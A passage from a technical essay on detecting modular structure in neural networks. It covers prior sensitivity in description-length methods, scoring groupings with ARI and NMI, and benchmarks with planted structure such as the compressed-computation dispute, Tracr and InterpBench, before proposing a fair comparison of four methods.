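The obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis with several priors and see what changes, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (2026) describes the usual global form, which measures how much a summary of the posterior can change across a whole set of allowed priors. For modules, the summary could be the probability that two units belong to the same module. In the 12-unit graph, if the only candidates are the planted division and no division, the probability of the planted division ranges from 1 to 97 per cent over the four codes, so a single figure for that graph would mostly reflect the choice of code.

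The result of a sweep over priors depends on which priors it includes. If it includes an equivalent sample size of 2 × 10⁻²⁰, hardly any arrows in the yeast graph will survive. Too narrow a sweep is worse, because it makes the results look more robust than they are. Changing the density of a flat block-model prior does not remove the square-root limit, and clustering would merge unrelated pieces that occur at a hundredth of the average frequency at every α from 1 to 10. A useful sweep has to change the form of the code as well as its settings.

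Sweeps can also take a lot of computation, because each new α for a Bayesian network requires another search. Silander and colleagues suggest a faster check, which is to find a graph with one α and then use several other values of α to score the graphs that differ from it by one arrow. The results can be hard to interpret, because the graph for a larger α does not always contain the graph for a smaller one. In one data set, raising α from 50 to 55 reduced the number of arrows from 15 to 14.

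### Learning the prior from the data

A hierarchical prior replaces a fixed assumption with one that the data can adjust. The nested block model is the clearest success, because it removes a known error without anyone having to specify the larger structure in advance. Further levels soon stop being useful. For group sizes, Peixoto shows that a more elaborate prior can improve the log probability only by order log N.

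The same idea applies to the equivalent sample size, α. Silander and colleagues averaged the score over α, with all values from 1 to 100 equally probable, and separately chose the α that gave the highest score. Both procedures selected the same graph in all 20 data sets. This agreement is encouraging, although the range from 1 to 100 is itself a prior, and they compared only graphs that were best for some α in that range. The best values of α ranged from 2 to 51, so the common default of 1 was too low for every data set.

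Another approach removes the adjustable number. Normalised maximum likelihood gives each possible data set the probability it has under its own best-fitting parameters, then divides by the sum over all possible data sets so that the probabilities add to 1. Silander, Leppä-aho and colleagues built a score for Bayesian networks from this code. The score has no α, is the same for Markov equivalent graphs, and produced simpler graphs than BDeu while predicting about as well. But the code does not remove the prior entirely. Grünwald and Roos note that for many models it becomes indistinguishable from a Bayesian code with Jeffreys' prior as the data grow. For most models with unbounded outcomes, such as activations, the sum is infinite unless the user supplies a weighting of the parameters, which they call a luckiness function.

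### Stable modules and known cases

A researcher can also report only the modules that appear under every reasonable code. This is easiest to do for pairs of units, by recording how often different codes and search runs put both units in the same module. Search runs are included because their results also vary. *Local network growth* tested a greedy search on two regular graphs whose best description can be written down by hand. The search produced descriptions up to a tenth longer than the shortest one and reported groups that were not needed to describe the graph. An error of that size is easily large enough to hide the difference between two priors.

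Requiring modules to be stable across all codes discards those that only the better codes can find. The 64 cliques would fail this test if it included a flat prior. It seems better to drop codes with a known fault first, then look for modules that are stable across the rest.

Choosing which codes to drop requires test cases with known answers. *Generation and analysis of synthetic data via Bayesian networks* (2024) calibrates a prior that penalises complicated graphs. It generates data from known graphs and picks the smallest penalty at which the true graph has a posterior probability above 0.85. The right penalty depends on the number of variables and examples, so a value calibrated on small networks may not suit large ones. The method also assumes that the real graph is much simpler than one with every possible arrow.

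Calibration can show that no setting works. The subcomponent clustering needs an α of at least 72 to keep unrelated pieces apart when they activate a hundredth as often as average. But at that value, two pieces of average frequency merge only if each is active more than 90 per cent of the time that the other is. A test that plants both rare and common mechanisms would expose this conflict, and the remedy would be to change the naming code rather than α.

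Researchers can learn a prior from examples more easily for neural networks than for most of the systems that block models describe. Peixoto notes that there is only one internet and one network of trade between countries, so there are no earlier examples to learn from. A researcher can train the same neural network architecture hundreds of times, choose the prior that gives the shortest descriptions on average, and apply it to a network that played no part in the choice. The prior would then capture properties such as typical edge densities, but this would not establish that the groups are the right ones, because the networks used to choose the prior have no labelled modules either.

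## Tests on networks whose structure is known

The only networks with labelled modules are those where a researcher planted them. A researcher can do this by merging unrelated tasks into one data set, choosing a toy problem with an obvious solution, compiling a program into the weights, or penalizing links between chosen groups during training. Except in the compiled case, the network may learn a different structure, so each test also has to show that the network uses the intended one.

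### Scoring the answer

Suppose a layer has 45 neurons in three planted groups of 15, and a method returns its own grouping. The names of the groups are arbitrary, so the usual scores look at pairs of neurons. There are 990 pairs, and the planted grouping puts 315 of them together. The Rand index is the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, whether together or apart. Two unrelated groupings agree on many pairs by accident, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

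ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E), with E = A · B / N.

Here N is the number of pairs, A and B are the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, S is the number that both put together, and E is the value of S expected by chance.

*Graph analysis and modularity of brain functional connectivity networks* (2017) uses normalised mutual information (NMI) instead, which measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Its maximum is also 1, but it is not corrected for chance.

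| Answer | Rand index | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three planted groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the groups merged | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Every neuron in its own group | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Three random groups of 15, on average | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0 |

Putting every neuron in its own group reveals no modular structure, yet this grouping has a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.45. An NMI is therefore hard to interpret without the number of groups or a chance level.

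A test also needs a control network without modules, because a method that always returns three groups will look good whenever three is the right number. ARI can't score the control, because when the planted answer is one undivided group, ARI is 0 whether the method returns two groups or twenty. The researcher has to count how often the method reports any division instead.

### Independent tasks

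In a simple 2017 test, Watanabe and colleagues set up three small networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs, gave them random weights, and deleted every weight with an absolute value of 1 or less. They merged the inputs and outputs of all three into one data set and trained a new network with 45 hidden neurons on it. Their method, a relative of the block model, then sorted the units of each layer into three groups, which matched the three original networks.

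This was an easy test because a description-length score would favour the planted groups by more than 400 bits if about half of the possible links within each group survive training and none cross between groups. In that case, the block model encodes the links between two layers in about 1,321 bits without groups and 884 bits with them. Watanabe and colleagues also fixed the number of groups by hand, judged from diagrams how well the detected groups matched the planted ones, and had no control without modules.

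A harder test added links between the three original networks. Each link connected a whole group in one layer to a whole group of another network in the next layer. The method still sorted the units almost correctly with seven links, but not with eight or more. Only twelve such links are possible, so with seven the three networks are no longer separate in any useful sense. The method groups units with similar connections, so it failed only once different groups had too many connections in common. The groups it recovers therefore need not be modules.

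The planted structure was in the data, so the trained network did not have to reproduce it. An L1 penalty made this likely, since links between unrelated inputs and outputs increase the penalty without reducing the error. In 2018 Watanabe and colleagues repeated the test with two hidden layers and measured which inputs affected each group and which outputs the group affected. Each group was affected only by the inputs of its own original network and affected only that network's outputs, which is evidence about function as well as wiring.

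Planted structure is a weaker test of a method when the tasks' inputs are correlated. In another experiment from 2017, Watanabe and colleagues mixed the first task's inputs into those of the other two. The correlation between how clear the groups were and error on new data was −0.58 with independent inputs, but −0.01 with 80 per cent mixing. When inputs are correlated, a network can perform well without dividing them according to the planted structure, so a method that fails to find that structure has not necessarily made a mistake.

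### Features in superposition

The weight matrix in the toy model of superposition has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the columns as the planted mechanisms. Standard matrix factorisations can't recover them, because factorising the weights of a two-dimensional model gives at most two components, however many features the model stores.

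The table compares two versions of parameter decomposition. The cosine column gives the mean max cosine similarity between the columns and the recovered parts. The last column gives the recovered parts' length relative to the true parts. Bushnaq and colleagues produced the results for stochastic decomposition.

| Model | Method | Cosine | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 |
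| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The cosines for the smaller model are weak evidence, because directions in a plane are easy to match by accident. The closest of five random directions would have a cosine of 0.79 on average, and the closest of 20, the number of subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues allowed, would average 0.98. The lengths are better evidence for this model, since a direction that matched by accident would be unlikely to have the right length too. In ten dimensions, the closest of 40 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.6, so a cosine near 1 is convincing.

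Braun and colleagues suspect that their attribution-based method finds parts that are too short because its complexity penalty conflicts with accurate reconstruction. The stochastic method, which drops that penalty, shows hardly any shrinkage. It also passed a test that the attribution-based method failed, in which Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged. A method prone to splitting might break this layer into one part per feature. In the two-dimensional model, the stochastic method used two parts, the fewest possible.

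These tests show that the optimisation can reach a known optimum. They are weaker evidence that the optimum is the network's mechanism, because the columns are considered the right answer for the same properties that the method selects for: they add up to the weights, the network needs few at a time, and each has rank one. In this model, it is hard to dispute that the columns are the right answer, since an absent feature multiplies its column by zero.

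Duplicate mechanisms are harder to recover. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested a toy model designed to contain them. If one mechanism already pushes an attention weight close to its maximum, a second one pushing the same way changes almost nothing, so the penalty on active parts favours switching the second one off. As expected, the decomposition missed many of the planted attention subcomponents and left them in the remainder of the weights, even though its description was short and reproduced the output.

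### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues also built a model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which they called compressed computation. For each of 100 inputs x, the model has to output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix spreads the inputs over 1,000 dimensions, a direct connection carries them to the output, and the 50 ReLU neurons add their results.

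The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Switching off half of the components at a time hardly changed the output as long as the components for the active inputs stayed on, but made it much worse when those components were off. Some components also computed part of a second function.

The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues also split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per input, but it represented the output matrix as a single component of rank 50, where the earlier method had found about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier method's error to a badly chosen k. Their own method makes a similar error when the penalty on importance is too high, breaking the output matrix into roughly one piece per feature. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, so the correct structure of this matrix was never really known.

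A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues objects that the decomposition explains the wrong matrix. Reading 100 inputs from a space of 1,000 dimensions is easy because they barely interfere. The output matrix performs the interesting step, getting 100 results out of 50 neurons, but the decomposition leaves it in one piece.

The larger problem is that the network doesn't compute 100 functions in the intended way. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to an accident of the design. The random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the direct connection mixes a little of every input into every output. To correct for this, the neurons have to produce

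y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where x is now the list of all inputs and the matrix M describes the unintended mixing.

A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average error of 0.0833, because its error is 1/6 on each ReLU it ignores and zero on the others. On sparse inputs, the trained network beat this simple solution only when M was present, and its advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M and continued training, the error immediately rose to the simple solution's level. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions in which M is strongest. Weights constructed from M alone also beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did.

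Each part of the decomposed input matrix may still correctly describe how one input feeds into the neurons. But with sparse inputs, splitting the matrix this way would give a short description of almost any weights, as it does in the toy model of superposition, so it was never good evidence that the network computes 100 functions. The same doubt applies to Braun and colleagues' two-layer version and the three-layer version that Bushnaq and colleagues added, because both have the same kind of random embedding and direct connection.

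Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, built a replacement network without the direct connection, and therefore without M. They trained it on the fourth power of its errors (L⁴ loss) instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so failing to learn half of the functions raises the loss more. With squared errors, the network still learned only 50 functions. With L⁴ loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution.

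Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the new network does this. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which they call a codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix identifies the input from the active neurons. To check this, they moved one input's activations onto another input's codeword, for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length. The strongest output was always the one for the input whose codeword they had used.

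Given the codewords, three numbers describe the remaining weights well enough to give a loss 1.13 times that of the original network. Listing the codewords takes about 2,400 bits, while listing all 10,000 weights at 8 bits each takes 80,000. A network built from artificial codewords did about as well, with 1.12 times the original loss. A recipe for generating such codewords could be shorter than the list of codewords, but it would describe a different network with similar behaviour.

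The L⁴ network is a much better test case than the one it replaces, because swapping activations shows that the network uses the proposed structure. No partition of its neurons can describe it, since every neuron serves several functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the network, but no results appear to be available yet.

### Compiled and constrained transformers

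*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences, into transformer weights. Because the weights are compiled rather than trained, the network's structure is known. This compiler produced the two small networks whose circuits ACDC recovered perfectly with zero ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested a circuit-finding method on four compiled programs, including ones that reverse or sort a list. The method compares inputs that use a circuit with inputs that don't, but a compiled network performs only one task, so every input uses its circuit.

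Compiled networks are unrealistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero and that none of the features are in superposition. The zeros would make compiled networks unusually easy for a compression criterion, because long runs of zeros have short descriptions.

InterpBench is a set of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits, 85 of them based on programs compiled into networks. Each part of a program's circuit corresponds to a chosen part of a larger transformer. During training, the researchers replaced an activation in the compiled network with its value on another input, did the same in the corresponding part of the larger transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also swapped activations in parts outside the circuit and penalised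 any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those parts can do some of the computation even when the circuit passes the first test.

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 InterpBench networks. ACDC clearly outperformed learned masks over whole components. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC, but plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC did much worse in tests on ordinary language models. One possible reason is that InterpBench favors ACDC, which tests edges with the same kind of swap used to train the networks.

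Swapping activations outside the planted circuit doesn't affect the output on the task's inputs. But the parts outside it can still contribute a constant signal, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so a method that sets activations to zero may correctly identify those parts as necessary. Each network also performs a single task, so finding its circuit means separating used parts from unused ones, which is easier than separating two modules that are both in use.

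Planting a circuit this way often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the benchmark. In 21 cases the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight.

### Networks trained to be modular

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, assigned neurons to four arbitrary groups before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their measure of clusterability is the share of the total squared weight that lies within groups:

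C = (sum of w² within groups) / (sum of all w²).

A random division into k equal groups scores about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, spectral clustering into two groups scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance. A small transformer trained with the reward learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) while C reached its maximum.

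Separating the networks into groups did not make the groups take on different functions. In the CIFAR-10 networks, some groups were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class such as trucks, but this also happened in networks trained without the reward. Without that comparison, the truck result would look like success. In the language model Gemma, the groups did not specialise in different kinds of chemistry question, with or without the reward.

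Circuits were smaller in the network trained with the reward. The circuit for an average CIFAR-10 class had 61 per cent more parameters in the ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues argue that deleting the links between groups can't explain this difference, because those links make up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Their small number may also explain why the groups failed to specialise. The reward applied to individual weight matrices, and the rest of the network could still mix information from different groups.

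Soligo and colleagues penalised long connections and let neurons exchange places during training, rather than choosing the groups in advance. With a strong penalty, the networks that steered an agent around obstacles split into independent parts for different directions of movement, and their success rate fell moderately. In another task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. Both parts of that network kept using the input that identifies the key, however strong the penalty, because neither could work without it. The correct description of that network is two modules that share an input, which a partition can't represent.

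The earlier edits to whole modules are good evidence that the network uses those modules. The detection algorithm's scores are less convincing because they measure the two quantities it optimises. Merging groups raised average isolation by 16.8 per cent and the adjusted Rand index between weight-based and activation-based groups by 33.7 per cent.

*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks to keep the information shared between two preset groups of neurons low, then clustered the neurons by the correlations between them. The recovered groups had an average NMI of 0.926 with the preset ones, compared with 0.018 in control networks without this training. Most of these tests lack such a control. If the reported spread of 0.224 is a standard deviation, a few networks must have failed almost completely, because NMI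 can't exceed 1. The correlations used for clustering are also closely related to the mutual information that the training minimized.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses description length as the training target. It fixes a partition in advance and adjusts the connections until that partition gives the shortest description of a random walk through the network's activity. Such a network could test whether a search algorithm finds the shortest description, but not whether the shortest description identifies the right modules, because training has already made the chosen partition the one with the shortest description.

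### Comparing four methods on the same networks

A fair comparison of a block model, spectral clustering, parameter decomposition and ablation would use several kinds of network, since each method has cases that suit it. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 or more neurons would be small enough to check and wide enough for a block model to gain from describing the groups. The set could include:

- networks trained on two unrelated tasks, with every weight between the tasks held at zero;
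- networks with hand-set weights in which two tasks share neurons, like a wider version of the mixed network;
- the L⁴ network, whose 100 functions overlap;
- networks with a backup copy of one mechanism;
- controls with the same number of nonzero weights, trained on one task in which every output depends on every input.

In the two-task networks, each task should be absent from some inputs, because parameter decomposition can't separate tasks that always run together. The researcher should rescale all ReLU neurons to a standard form. No method should receive the number of modules in advance. The ablation method should therefore remove one neuron at a time, record the damage to every output, and group neurons that cause similar damage.

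The methods produce different kinds of output, so the test needs a common format, which could be a list of vectors that add up to the network's weights. Parameter decomposition already produces such a list. In a network with one hidden layer, groups of neurons can be converted to this format by representing each group as the vector of all weights into and out of it.

Mean max cosine similarity is too lenient for comparing these vectors with the planted ones, because it lets one recovered part match several planted parts and ignores surplus recovered parts. A stricter score pairs each planted part with at most one recovered part, adds the cosines, and divides the sum by the number of planted or recovered parts, whichever is larger. The table applies both scores to the original mixed network, leaving out the neurons' constants.

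| Answer | Mean max cosine | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| The two planted jobs | 1 | 1 |
| The best grouping of neurons | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| No division at all | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Every weight on its own | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Even the stricter score gives 0.86 to a grouping that doesn't separate the tasks. The test should therefore also remove each recovered part and measure how much performance drops on each task. Shuffled networks would give the chance level for both measures.

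Because the planted structure is known, the researcher can also tell whether a compression method failed because of its search or its code, which a test on an ordinary network can't show. The search is at fault if the planted structure has a shorter description than the structure the method returned. The code is at fault if the returned structure has the shorter description, provided that ablation confirms that the network uses the planted structure.

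The tests need many controls. A method that reports no modules in any of 20 controls could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 60 controls, the upper limit falls to about 5 per cent.

No published study appears to have compared these four methods on the same networks. Of the studies described here, Gupta and colleagues come closest, but the five methods they evaluate all search for the circuit behind a behaviour chosen in advance.
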